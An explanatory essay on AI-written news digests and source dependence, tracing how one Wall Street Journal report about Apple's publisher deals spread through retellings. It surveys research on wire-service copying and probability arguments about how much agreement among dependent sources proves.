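# AI news digests and the number of original sources behind them

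## What AI news digests are and how many people use them

An AI news digest is a summary of news that an AI system writes from several sources. It arrives on a schedule or in answer to a question, and the system often tailors it to each reader. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini write digests, and so do some search engines and phones. Editors at newspapers, broadcasters and websites used to choose which of the day's events to include, which accounts to believe and what order to present them in. Software now does part of this work, mostly using material from those same newsrooms.

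### One story on its way to a reader

In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had approached news publishers about paying for their articles for use in Siri AI, the rebuilt version of its voice assistant. The Journal's reporters got the details from people they had spoken to, and they described the money cautiously. 9to5Mac's *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access* quotes them as writing that Apple had "discussed a possible nine-figure budget". The Journal's article was an original report, meaning the first published account of a fact, based on the reporter's own inquiry through sources such as witnesses, documents or presence at the event.

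Other outlets then retold the Journal's report. (An outlet is any news organisation or site that publishes reports, whether its own or copied.) Engadget, in *Apple is reportedly turning to publishers for help with Siri AI*, credited the Journal and noted that it had named no publishers. TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content* kept the word "possible" and added that Apple had declined to comment. MacRumors ran *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* (2026). PhoneArena's version differed most from the original, with the subheading "Apple proposes a $100+ million deal to publishers". The number is defensible, since nine figures start at $100 million, but Apple had discussed the budget as a possibility and PhoneArena reported it as an offer.

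Suppose a reader has asked ChatGPT for a technology briefing every morning. Before writing each one, the system searches an index and fetches pages, a step known as retrieval. The Journal's article is behind a paywall, as PhoneArena noted, so the system might well use Engadget, TechRepublic and PhoneArena instead. It writes a sentence or two, perhaps saying that Apple is offering publishers over $100 million, and attaches three citations, the links or named sources a digest gives for its claims.

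This imagined briefing cites three outlets, but their coverage comes from one original report, so the claim has only one independent origin. The sentence is faithful to PhoneArena but misstates what the Journal published. People often confuse these three measures, and a digest can do well on one and badly on another.

Original sources also have to be counted separately for each claim. On 30 November 2026 Apple itself announced partnerships with a long list of publishers, which gave a separate source for the claim that it was making such deals. The announcement gave no sum, so it did not confirm the nine-figure budget.

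The next day, the Deccan Chronicle, an Indian newspaper, ran a Reuters report on the announcement, *Apple Taps News Publishers to Power Responses From Siri AI* (2026), and credited it to Reuters. Wire services such as Reuters, AP and AFP sell their reports to many outlets, a practice much older than AI digests. A digest that cited the Deccan Chronicle for this story would be pointing to Reuters' work.

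### The products, as they stand in late 2026

The simplest kind of AI news digest is a chatbot's prose answer to a question about an event. Siri AI is the newest example. Under the November partnerships, it can use reporting from AP, the BBC, CNN, The Guardian, The Washington Post, Newsmax and many others, including local papers such as The Detroit News. Apple promises links to the sources behind each answer. At the time of the announcement, Siri AI was still in beta and was unavailable to iPhone owners in the EU.

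Search engines put a similar text above their lists of links. Google's version is AI Overviews. By March 2026 Google had introduced it in every market that the Reuters Institute surveys except France, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). (The institute is a research centre at the University of Oxford. It shares a name with the news agency.)

Phones summarize alerts from news apps. Apple turned these summaries off for news apps in mid-January 2025, after the BBC and others objected that the summaries misrepresented their headlines, according to 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. Apple restored them that September in iOS 26, and 9to5Mac found that each one now has a footer marking it as Apple's summary. The summaries were off for about eight months, but MacRumors, in its article on the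 publisher talks, put the gap at "more than a year". A briefing that fetched that article for the Siri story could also have repeated the mistake.

Other digests are scheduled briefings, which arrive each day without the user having to ask again. OpenAI launched one, ChatGPT Pulse, on 25 September 2025 for subscribers to its Pro plan. It researched overnight and delivered a set of cards in the morning. Public news was a small part of it. The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) include London travel tips, ideas for trail runs and a reminder to buy a birthday present. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, lists "News & trends" as one of five signals that shaped the cards, alongside the user's saved memories, feedback and connected apps.

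Pulse no longer exists as a separate product. OpenAI began winding it down in June 2026, as Engadget reported in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026), and moved its daily updates into scheduled tasks, which are instructions that ChatGPT carries out at set times. Paying users got scheduled tasks first. By November free accounts had them too, limited to three active tasks that run at most once a day, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Eligible paid plans allow hourly runs. Users write the instructions themselves, so a task can produce a digest of public news or do something unrelated to news, such as track a parcel delivery.

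Google's two scheduled products focus even more on the user's private life. Google presented Daily Brief, a morning summary in the Gemini app, in May 2026 (*Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments*) and later made it free in the US (9to5Google, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*, 2026). The summary opens with tasks that have deadlines and closes with long-term goals. It draws on the user's Gmail, Google Calendar and Gemini chats, according to Google's page for *Daily Brief*. Dreambeans, which makes a daily collection of personalised "stories", opened to all adult accounts in the US on 10 September 2026. Google's *Dreambeans* (2026) lists places to explore, shows to watch and upcoming events as typical topics. The app uses whichever Google services the user connects, such as Photos and YouTube.

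The AI digests that matter for public events are chatbot answers, search summaries, phone alerts and scheduled tasks that users have set up to follow the news. The products that look most like a morning paper are mostly about other things.

Some smaller projects only produce news digests. Patrick Meenan, a software developer who was tired of duplicate stories and clickbait in his feeds, built a site that summarizes them every hour. *news-tldr.com* (Meenan, 2026) describes a pipeline that collects every article it can, merges duplicates and puts the top news first. Meenan chose the feeds himself and deliberately included foreign and domestic sources with both left-wing and right-wing leanings.

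### What an editor does, and what a digest takes over

An editor chooses which events to cover, checks the reporter's account and decides which stories go at the top. When a story turns out to be wrong, the editor corrects it and answers for the mistake to readers, and sometimes to a court.

Digests take over almost all selection and ordering. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026), a study of how owners shape US news sites, divides editorial choice into three measurable parts: which events an outlet covers, which other sites it links to, and where it places a story on the front page. An AI digest makes a version of each choice every time it runs. A personal briefing makes them for one reader, so each person may see a different front page. Meenan's site is a mixed case because a person picked the sources and software does the rest.

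An editor can check a story by calling the reporter to ask who the source was, or by holding it until a second person confirms it. A system that works from published pages can compare them with one another, but five retellings of the Journal's article would agree on the main points without confirming them. Some companies check the sources instead of the stories. According to the Pew Research Center's newsletter, NewsGuard, a startup that rates news sites, is launching a chatbot that draws only on sources it has rated as reliable. This keeps out the worst sites but cannot catch an error in a story from a reliable one.

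Apple leaves it to readers to check its news notification summaries. People who turn on summaries for news apps see a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac reported the wording in *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. A reader who follows the warning has to open the original article, which is the effort the summary was supposed to save.

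AI news digests are worst at correcting errors. A newspaper can add a note to an article on its site, where later readers will find it. Cards in OpenAI's Pulse disappeared after a day unless the user had saved or replied to them, so there was no public page to correct. The journalists whose work a digest garbles may be best placed to notice its errors, but they can only complain about the ones they happen to see. Complaints did work in the BBC's case, though Apple responded by switching off the summaries for every news app. On responsibility for mistakes, OpenAI told users at launch that Pulse "won't always get things right" and gave them a thumbs-down button.

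### How many people use them

Chatbots are still a minor source of news, but their use is growing fast. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 found that 10% of people across its markets use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It is also higher among people who follow the news closely, at 18% of the most intensive news consumers compared with 7% of those who look at the news once a day. Most people who get news from chatbots therefore use other sources too, which gives them some chance of noticing a chatbot's errors.

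In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 2% of US adults said they often get news from chatbots and 7% said they sometimes do.

Across 45 markets, 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions about a story. This is the most common use in 33 of those markets, though in Canada and the UK summaries come first. Overall, 35% ask for the latest news, 34% ask for a summary, 33% ask whether a news source is reliable, and 30% ask for a story in easier terms.

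Their reasons are similar. The most common, at 42%, is wanting more depth or explanation, while 39% find AI faster than other ways of getting news and 35% use chatbots to compile stories from different outlets. The last group is the most relevant here because these readers want breadth. Whether they get it depends on how many original reports the outlets' stories draw on, which a list of links doesn't show.

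Only 20% of the general public trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is higher among chatbot users (44%) than non-users (17%), but the survey doesn't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or using them builds trust. Even among people who get news from chatbots, about half said in the Pew survey that they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, and just 24% found it easy to tell what is true.

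Search summaries reach far more people, since people see them without having to choose or trust them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. In the previous week, 54% had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches, while 6% had used a generative AI system to get news. The share who had seen such an answer was 70% in Argentina and 29% in France, where Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews.

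The two numbers don't measure the same thing. The 54% covers searches on any subject, so a summary about a recipe or a rash counts as much as one about an election. Google also doesn't show AI Overviews for some news searches, especially those about breaking stories, and shows a row of original articles instead. When the Reuters Institute tried searches in the UK about the Iran war, queries about the latest events didn't bring up a summary, but broader background questions still could. The share of people who get news from search summaries is therefore below 54%, but these surveys don't show by how much.

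Even so, a growing number of people now get some of their news from text that software has assembled from other people's reporting. In the Apple story, five outlets repeated one newsroom's findings, and a briefing based on those five could have looked well sourced while getting the money wrong. As AI systems do more of the selecting and merging, will public knowledge depend on fewer original reports, and will errors then spread further and be caught later?

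## How far news already depended on wire services and copied text

Newspapers and websites published each other's text, and far more of the news agencies' text, long before AI systems began summarizing news. So when three citations in a digest lead back to one reporter, the AI may have had nothing to do with it. Showing that digests reduce the supply of original reports requires knowing how limited that supply was before them.

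### How one dispatch becomes many stories

Newspapers jointly set up the first news agencies in the 1830s and 1840s to make foreign reporting cheaper and cover more of the world, according to Boumans, Trilling and colleagues (2018) in *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round*. An agency reporter covers a trial or reads a committee's report, then writes a dispatch that goes to every subscriber at once. Subscribers can print the dispatch whole, trim it or build on it. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, note that a number of French news sites automatically post the dispatches they want from Agence France-Presse (AFP).

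Readers often can't tell when a news story has been copied from a wire service. *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, quotes a section editor at a British national daily who said it was common to cut and paste a story from the Press Association, Britain's main domestic news agency, and "re-nose it a bit to mask where it's come from".

They also followed one health story from press release to newspaper. On 23 March 2006 the British Medical Journal issued a release about a review of 89 studies that had found no clear evidence that the omega 3 fats in oily fish protect health. The British Heart Foundation responded with its own release, telling people not to stop eating fish. A PA reporter combined the two releases and added one fact. The Mercury wire service, which distributes copy from regional agencies, sent out a reworded version of the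 journal's release.

The next morning the Daily Mail gave the story half a page under the byline "Daily Mail Reporter", and its text followed Mercury's almost sentence by sentence. The Mirror, the Sun and the Express ran short unsigned items from the same copy. The Guardian reworded the journal's press release and added some detail on official dietary advice. The Independent ran the story on its front page. About half of the article's material was new, but its Heart Foundation quotations came straight from the release. Nigel Hawkes of The Times appears to be the only newspaper journalist covering the story who used the journal article itself.

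### British news in 2006

Lewis and colleagues at Cardiff University examined every domestic news item in their chosen outlets during two weeks, one in March and one in April 2006. That gave them 2,207 items from the Guardian, the Independent, The Times, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail, and 402 from the BBC and ITV evening news and two BBC radio programmes. They chose the serious end of the market because they expected to find the least copying there.

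For each item, the researchers looked for agency copy, press releases and earlier coverage on the same subject, then judged how much of the item came from that material. The work was slow because the outlets rarely said what they had used.

| Where the item's content came from | Press (%) | Broadcast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All from wires or other media | 30 | 16 |
| Mainly from wires or other media | 19 | 11 |
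| A mix of this and other information | 13 | 20 |
| Mainly other information | 8 | 18 |
| Wire copy existed but the outlet did not use it | 5 | 5 |
| No evidence of wire or other media copy | 25 | 30 |

Nearly half of the newspaper items therefore came wholly or mainly from text others had already written. The rows add up to 49%, though the study's summary gives 47%. Agencies supplied most of this text, although "other media" also includes rival papers. At least some PA copy appeared in 47% of newspaper items and some of Mercury's in 17%, while 11% repeated material from other outlets.

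Only 1% of the newspaper items credited an agency, while 72% carried a named journalist's byline. One of these bylined items was a front-page Telegraph story about broken sewer pipes at Wembley stadium. Most of its main facts and quotations were in PA's copy from the day before, and the rest had appeared in the Sun and the Evening Standard.

Broadcasters copied less. Their shortest items, which a presenter reads out in a few seconds, relied most on wires and press releases, while longer items left room for interviews.

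Public relations material was the other big source of ready-made text. In the study, 19% of newspaper items and 17% of broadcast items consisted wholly or mostly of it. These figures are minimums, because the researchers mostly counted public relations only where they could find the material behind a story, such as a press release. Another 13% of newspaper items appeared to come from public relations, but the researchers couldn't trace a source. Good publicity work often leaves no such material to find. The publicist Mark Borkowski told them that his firm had promoted a television presenter's comeback without appearing to seek publicity, by passing selected remarks to individual journalists.

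Wire copy and public relations material also overlap, which complicates any count of independent origins. Of 259 items that seemed to come entirely from public relations, 47% closely matched wire copy. In those cases the agency had mostly passed on a press office's account, so a newspaper would have been wrong to treat the dispatch as the agency's own reporting. Counting wire copy, other media and public relations together, 60% of newspaper items came wholly or mainly from ready-made material, and the researchers could identify none in 12%.

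Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *Four rumours and an explanation*, attribute newspapers' use of agency copy and press releases to workload. Across six national dailies, the average number of editorial pages, excluding advertising, rose from 14.6 in 1985 to 41 in 2006, measured in broadsheet pages, while editorial staff numbers at the newspaper companies stayed roughly level. At the Sun's publisher, editorial staff grew from 417 to 485 between 1995 and 2004, while the Sun's editorial pages more than doubled. The paper argues that publishers needed the extra pages to stay profitable as circulation and revenue fell, and filled them with agency copy and press releases.

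Page counts are only a rough guide to reporters' workloads. They include supplements, so they don't show that each news reporter was filing three times as many stories. But reporters' own accounts also suggest that workloads rose. Of 42 journalists the Cardiff team canvassed, 30 thought journalists were producing more stories than a decade earlier. The agencies had no spare capacity either. PA's industry correspondent said he wrote about ten stories a day, up from no more than three when he joined 25 years before.

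### The same dispatches online

The web increased the number of places to read the news much faster than the number of reporters. *Prospects for a Democratic Information Society* (Paterson, 2003) compared coverage of 15 big international stories from the first half of 2001 on 16 news sites with copy from Reuters and AP, looking for shared strings of five words or more. On the web portals (Yahoo, Lycos, Excite and AOL), 85% of the text matched. Sites that claimed to do their own reporting averaged 43%, ranging from 33% at CNN to 53% at ABC. The BBC's site used substantially less agency text than its American counterparts.

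A well-known example from Paterson is a 642-word CNN story about UN troops in the Congo, in which 553 words matched Reuters and 29 matched AP. He calls the story typical, but its 86% match with Reuters is far above CNN's average. He also concedes that his method was far from perfect, and his sample of 15 stories was small. His follow-up, *International news on the internet* (Paterson, 2007), covered 2001 to 2006 and again found that most people's online international news came from just two agencies.

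To study copying across the main Dutch news outlets, Boumans and colleagues compared all 119,452 articles that the Dutch agency ANP issued in 2014 with 247,161 articles from three national newspapers, in print and online, and from Nu.nl, an online-only news site. They left out opinion, lifestyle, weather and regional news. Their software scored each pair of texts from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words). It recorded a link at 0.65 or above if the agency's text had come out on the same day or up to two days earlier.

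By that test, 48.4% of the articles drew mainly on ANP. The share averaged 23% in print and 68% online, and ranged from 12% in the printed Telegraaf to 75% at Nu.nl. A second measure counted the edits needed to turn the dispatch into the article, ignoring simple cuts. The typical linked article online was a shortened dispatch with at most a word or two changed. Nu.nl took the largest share of its stories from ANP but rewrote them more than the newspapers' websites did.

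The gap between print and online is probably smaller than it looks. For two of the newspapers, the researchers could collect only the free part of the site, and newspapers have good reason to put their own reporting behind the paywall. But the free part is what most casual readers see, and a digest that can't get past paywalls would draw on the same agency-heavy pages.

Dutch readers had a better chance than British readers of knowing when an article came from a news agency, so the British habit of hiding agency copy was evidently a choice. Nu.nl credited the agency in 96% of the articles taken from it, and de Volkskrant's website did so in 95%. De Telegraaf never did, in print or online.

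Cagé and colleagues covered more outlets than anyone else and also considered when each article was published. They gathered 2.5 million documents, everything that 86 French news outlets published online in 2013 along with Reuters' French dispatches. Software sorted these into 25,215 news events by comparing their vocabulary. Within each event, it ordered the articles by publication time and searched each one for passages of at least 100 characters that had appeared in an earlier article.

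Only 32.6% of the text in those events was new. The average article was 36.5% original, but about 22% of articles were entirely original and more than half were less than a fifth original. Most of the copying was legal and paid for. On average, 61% of an article's text had appeared earlier at another outlet, and the figure falls to 15.9% when agency copy is excluded. Only 3.4% of articles named the competitor whose words they used.

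The 33% figure covers only articles that belonged to an event, although Cagé and colleagues' abstract presents it as a share of online content in general. An event had to have more than ten articles from at least two outlets. Two-thirds of the documents didn't qualify, many of them local papers' stories about purely local matters, which nobody else had a reason to copy.

New text also often contains no new reporting. In 84.5% of the events, the information was already public, for example because a ministry or company had announced it. The first outlet to post the announcement counts as original and the rest as copiers, though none of them uncovered the information. About 7% of events began with an outlet's own reporting, and 1.3% with an investigation.

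### Who found out anything new

To measure original reporting rather than copied wording, researchers have to read the stories, so they can cover far fewer of them. Pew Research Center's *How News Happens* (2010) identified 53 outlets that regularly produced local news in Baltimore, from television stations to one-person blogs, and followed six big storylines through one week of July 2009. It found that 83% of the stories contained no previously unpublished information.

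Traditional media produced 95% of the stories that contained something new. General newspapers accounted for 48%, local television for 28%, and specialist business and legal papers for 13%. The Baltimore Sun and the television station WBAL did almost all the reporting behind that week's 78 pieces on juvenile justice. The Sun ran 12 stories on the state's budget cuts, six in print and six online, down from 49 in a comparable week in 1991.

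Even the new information usually came from officials. Government initiated 63% of the stories, with the police as the most frequent source, while the press initiated 14%. When the University of Maryland, Baltimore became a test site for the swine flu vaccine, nearly all the coverage came from the university's news release and press conference.

In one case that went against the pattern, a small local website discovered that the state transit agency planned to put listening devices on buses. No other outlet noticed for days. Then a Sun reporter picked up the story, and within hours the agency had dropped the plan. Ten of the 14 local stories, and another 12 outside Baltimore, appeared after that and still described the plan as something that might happen. Many outlets reported the story, but it had perhaps two independent origins.

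Six storylines in one American city can't represent news in general. The researchers also chose them from the week's biggest stories, which most outlets feel obliged to repeat. Still, this study comes closest of these to counting independent origins.

### Newer measurements

Recent work suggests that this kind of copying is still routine. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports that a text-matching program linked 37,705 news articles, 18.9% of the sample, to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from wire services, syndication or newspapers under the same owner. The earliest version in a group of copies was most often on Reuters' site or on a site that carried AP or Canadian Press material.

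The 18.9% figure is well below the French and Dutch figures, but the studies divide by different things. In the French data, 620,760 articles contained text from another outlet. That is 73% of the articles grouped into events but 24% of everything the outlets published, and the 24% is the fairer comparison. The newer program also used a stricter test, since it looked for near-copies of articles while the French one counted any shared passage of 100 characters. The two results therefore can't establish whether copying rose, fell or stayed the same.

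Agencies also borrow from one another, so two agencies that agree about an event abroad may be relying on the same reporter. *Rewrite the News* (2026) traced sentences in articles by STA, the Slovenian national agency, back to dispatches from foreign agencies and found 4,004 matches after removing false ones. The borrowed sentences were mostly in the middle of articles, where background usually goes. Borrowing peaked in 2023 during a national crisis and again in 2025 during heavy coverage of international politics.

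### The case for wire services

Wire copy can still be good journalism. Boumans and colleagues worry about how much Dutch news comes from one agency, but they also call agencies "high-quality sources" and see nothing wrong in principle with using them.

The strongest argument for wire services is their reach. Thousands of outlets send people to a war, as Paterson points out, but at most other times the agencies provide almost all international coverage. No regional paper could keep a correspondent in every capital, so without a wire service its readers would get less foreign news rather than a wider variety of it. Paterson describes one attempt at an alternative, OutThereNews, which a former Reuters correspondent helped to found in 1996. It built a network of 41 correspondents in 32 countries, but its backers withdrew in 2001, while it was reporting from inside Afghanistan.

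Agencies also have a reputation for accuracy, and they sell to clients of every political colour, who would notice lapses. That gives them a reason to be accurate, but none of these studies measured how often dispatches are wrong, and the Cardiff team came across a PA story that attached a figure to the wrong year. Copying word for word at least adds no new mistakes, whereas PhoneArena's rewording turned Apple's possible budget into an offer.

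Wire copy also lets a newsroom put its effort elsewhere. Michael White, then an assistant editor at the Guardian, told the Cardiff researchers that it was often good raw material and saved typing. Of the five papers in their sample, the Guardian relied least on ready-made text, but just over half of its stories came mainly from such text.

The serious objection to relying on agencies is that if one ignores a subject, all the outlets that depend on it will probably miss that subject too, however accurate its dispatches are. Paterson went through two days of scripts from AP's television service in the summer of 2000. Of 99 stories, 63 were about rich Western countries and 28 about the developing world, where most people live. Six concerned China, directly or indirectly. Two quiet summer days are weak evidence for the exact proportions, but a hundred websites taking the same feed would have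 had the same gaps.

### What matching text cannot prove

Two articles with the same wording share a source, but a reporter may still have checked the facts. A reporter who phones the police and confirms a dispatch may print it unchanged, so readers can't tell from the text that the call was made. In the Cardiff survey, 34 of the 42 journalists said that their profession checked public relations material always or more often than not, though two-thirds said that checking in general had declined. The printed stories give some support to this concern, since half of the newspaper items with a single main source included no other information or opinion.

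Shared wording does not always mean that one outlet copied the other, because a newspaper and an agency can both quote the same press release. Boumans and colleagues set their threshold high for this reason. Lewis and colleagues accept the possibility but think it unlikely to explain much of the shared wording, since most journalists look at the wires before they write.

It is easier to make the opposite mistake and count a copied story as original, because a rewritten dispatch can pass a text-matching test. Cagé and colleagues therefore treat their copying figures as a lower limit. "Re-nosing" a PA story is meant to make it look original.

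The studies also offer weak evidence of change over time. The Cardiff team tracked page counts over two decades but measured copying in only two weeks of 2006. The evidence that reliance on the wires had grown comes from journalists' memories. Of 34 press and broadcast journalists, 27 said they used agency copy more than before.

Timing is sometimes better evidence than wording that an outlet relied on a news agency. In the French data, when an agency broke a story, the second outlet published within 11 minutes half of the time, which is long enough to check a fact by phone. In 5% of cases it took one second or less, so any checking was the agency's.

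## Why many reports can amount to one piece of evidence

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, section 265), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that the news in it is true. He uses the example to explain why picturing a timetable can't confirm that someone has remembered a train's departure time correctly, since the picture comes from the same memory. Likewise, a second copy of a newspaper can't confirm the first. The mistake is obvious when both copies have the same name at the top, but harder to see when five French news sites post the same AFP dispatch, because they look like five different newspapers.

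Source dependence means that two reports agree because one copied the other or both copied a third. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than if they were independent, and probability theory provides a way to calculate how much weaker.

### What each extra report is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. A newspaper then reports it. The reader believes the paper is four times as likely to publish such a report if the rumour is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by this ratio and gets 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

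If four more reporters investigate separately and are just as reliable, each of their reports also multiplies the odds by four. Together, the five reports give odds of 1,024 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4), a probability of 99.9%.

If the other four reports are copies, they would have appeared whether the first was right or wrong. Once the reader has seen the first report, each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Someone who mistakes the copies for independent reports will put the chance of error at about one in a thousand when it is one in five.

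Independent sources can still agree most of the time. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that if two sources are each right five times out of six, they must both be right, and therefore agree, at least two-thirds of the time. Whether they are independent depends on whether a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other more likely.

Several reports can amount to one piece of evidence even when none was copied from another. Barnett imagines millions of people who have each learned the same method for telling the sex of a chicken, which is right 90% of the time. They have never met, and they never misapply the method. When they all judge a chicken to be male, an onlooker should be only 90% confident that they are right, because any one of them would have given the same verdict. Similarly, if ten reporters each phone the same police spokesman and he is mistaken, all ten will be wrong,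 even though each did their own work. A count of original reports can therefore overstate the evidence.

### Sources that partly overlap

Most news sources are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Suppose several outlets estimate the size of a crowd. Their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two outlets have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of *n* such estimates is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

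*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five outlets with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent outlets. Adding more outlets hardly helps, because their combined worth can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or 1.25.

| Correlation between errors | Five sources are worth | A hundred sources are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
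| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the errors of a hundred sources have a correlation of even 0.2, the sources together provide less information than five independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a more general model and found that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly when errors are positively correlated.

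The formula is hard to apply to news because neither the studies of copied text nor concentration indexes supply a value for *r*. The studies measured shared wording, which isn't the same as shared error. The indexes measure how citations are spread across outlets, so they would count five sites running one dispatch as five sources.

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a group votes on a yes-or-no question, and each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently of the others, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows. Five independent outlets that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time, and 11 such outlets do so 92% of the time.

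The theorem fails when voters copy. If three of the five outlets take their answer from the same agency, they always form a majority. The majority is then right only as often as the agency, 70% of the time, however accurate the other two are.

Barnett also describes a student, Dawn, who answers a logic problem by looking at three friends' answers and adopting the most common one. She may well be more reliable than any of them, but anyone who has already seen the three answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, a digest that repeats what most of its sources report may be more accurate than a typical source, but it doesn't further confirm them.

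### How a few early decisions can mislead everyone

Even sensible people who do their own research can end up copying one another, in what economists call an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee modelled the process in 1992. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch did so independently the same year, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review, traces the field's central ideas to these two papers and another by Welch from 1992.

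In a news version of their model, editors decide one after another whether to run a rumour that is equally likely to be true or false. Each editor has a private lead that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier editors decided but not their leads. An editor who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first editor has only one lead and follows it. The second editor can infer that lead from the first editor's decision. If the second editor's own lead agrees with it, the second editor makes the same decision. If the two leads conflict, they cancel out, and the second editor tosses a coin.

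Suppose the first two editors have run the story and the third has an unfavourable lead. The first editor must have had a favourable lead. The second either had one too or had an unfavourable lead and won the toss. The chance that both would run the story is 59.5% if it is true and 19.5% if it is false, a ratio of about three to one. The third editor's unfavourable lead reduces the odds that the story is true to about 1.3 to 1. The third editor therefore still runs it, and would also have run it with a favourable lead.

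The fourth editor can see this, so the third decision carries no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also publishes, as does every later editor. If the first two reject the story, every later editor rejects it too. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third editor is in the same position as the first.

When a story is true, the first two editors both publish it 59.5% of the time, both reject it 19.5% of the time, and split 21% of the time. A split restarts the process, so the share of cascades that end on the wrong answer is 19.5 divided by 79, or 24.7%. If leads are right with probability *p*, this share is (2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

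An editor working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and a thousand editors deciding one after another would do only slightly better. If they pooled their leads and went with the majority, they would almost never be wrong. But when they decide in sequence, none of the information in their leads reaches the other editors after the first few decisions.

Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a version in which people see one another's evidence as well as their decisions. Each new piece of evidence is then available to everyone, even if the person who holds it follows the crowd, and enough contrary evidence eventually changes people's behaviour. Similarly, an editor can weigh the evidence behind another outlet's story if it names its witnesses and documents, but if it cites only "reports", the editor learns little more than that the outlet decided to publish.

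A small amount of new public evidence can also reverse a cascade, because everyone in it is relying on the first few decisions. An early correction could therefore do a lot of good if the editors who had repeated the error saw it.

The model is much simpler than a newsroom. It assumes that all leads are equally good, that everyone sees every earlier decision, and that nobody can gather more evidence before deciding, such as by phoning a witness. It shows that careful people can produce a worthless consensus, but it doesn't show that a quarter of widely repeated stories are false.

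### The same number of errors, made together

Relying on fewer sources doesn't necessarily make the average reader wrong more often. Suppose every outlet gets 2% of its claims wrong. If everyone relies on one outlet, they will all believe the same 20 false claims out of 1,000. If readers are divided among ten independent outlets, each reader will still believe about 20 false claims, but readers of different outlets will mostly believe different ones.

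With ten outlets, a majority would be wrong about the same claim roughly once in 80 million claims. At least one outlet would be wrong about 183 of the 1,000 claims, and in practically all of those cases another outlet would report the truth. An editor, rival or reader who compares the reports can notice the conflict and look into it. With one outlet, all 20 errors go out without a competing account, so people have less reason to check them.

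The benefit depends on someone comparing the outlets. A reader who sees only one of the ten is no better informed than before, unless they also see another outlet's correction. More sources also mean more disputes to sort out, and the one outlet that disagrees with the rest will occasionally be right.

Concentration can reduce the number of errors. If the only remaining source is an agency that gets 0.5% of its claims wrong, the average reader's false beliefs fall from 20 per 1,000 claims to five, but all readers then share the same five. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the shared errors are and how long they last, which an average error rate doesn't measure.

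### Does a repeater add anything?

Outlets don't repeat everything they receive, and some of them check before they publish. Philosophers disagree about how much their agreement should then count.

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but a thousand followers who agree with the guru provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

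Goldman then extends the argument to people who don't always repeat what a source says. Suppose X has made a claim and Y might repeat it. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to repeat the claim when it is true than when it is false. If the chance is the same either way, Y is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector", and Y's agreement is worthless as evidence even if Y repeats X only 40% of the time. For example, an outlet that runs two in five agency stories, choosing the ones that fit the space, adds no evidence that those stories are true.

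Y's agreement with X counts as additional evidence if Y would have caught at least some of X's mistakes. Y might have witnessed the event separately, or might have listened to X's reasons, looked for flaws in them and found none. A newspaper that checks an agency story with the police before running it can add evidence in this way.

In *When experts disagree* (2007), David Coady rejects the general principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, and offers a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, explains the reasoning with a weather forecast. Sensible people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather but be good judges of meteorologists, so their trust is some evidence that the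 forecaster deserves it.

Jennifer Lackey reached a similar conclusion in 2013 by distinguishing two kinds of dependence. In the autonomous kind, people rely entirely on someone else's word but assess that person's reliability, watch for signs of error and compare the claim with what they already know. In the other kind, they repeat the claim without these checks. Lackey holds that autonomous agreement adds support. She also argues, in Alves and Posselt's account, that people who assert a claim take responsibility for it, which gives their hearers a further reason to believe it. A newspaper similarly takes responsibility for a story when it puts its own name on it.

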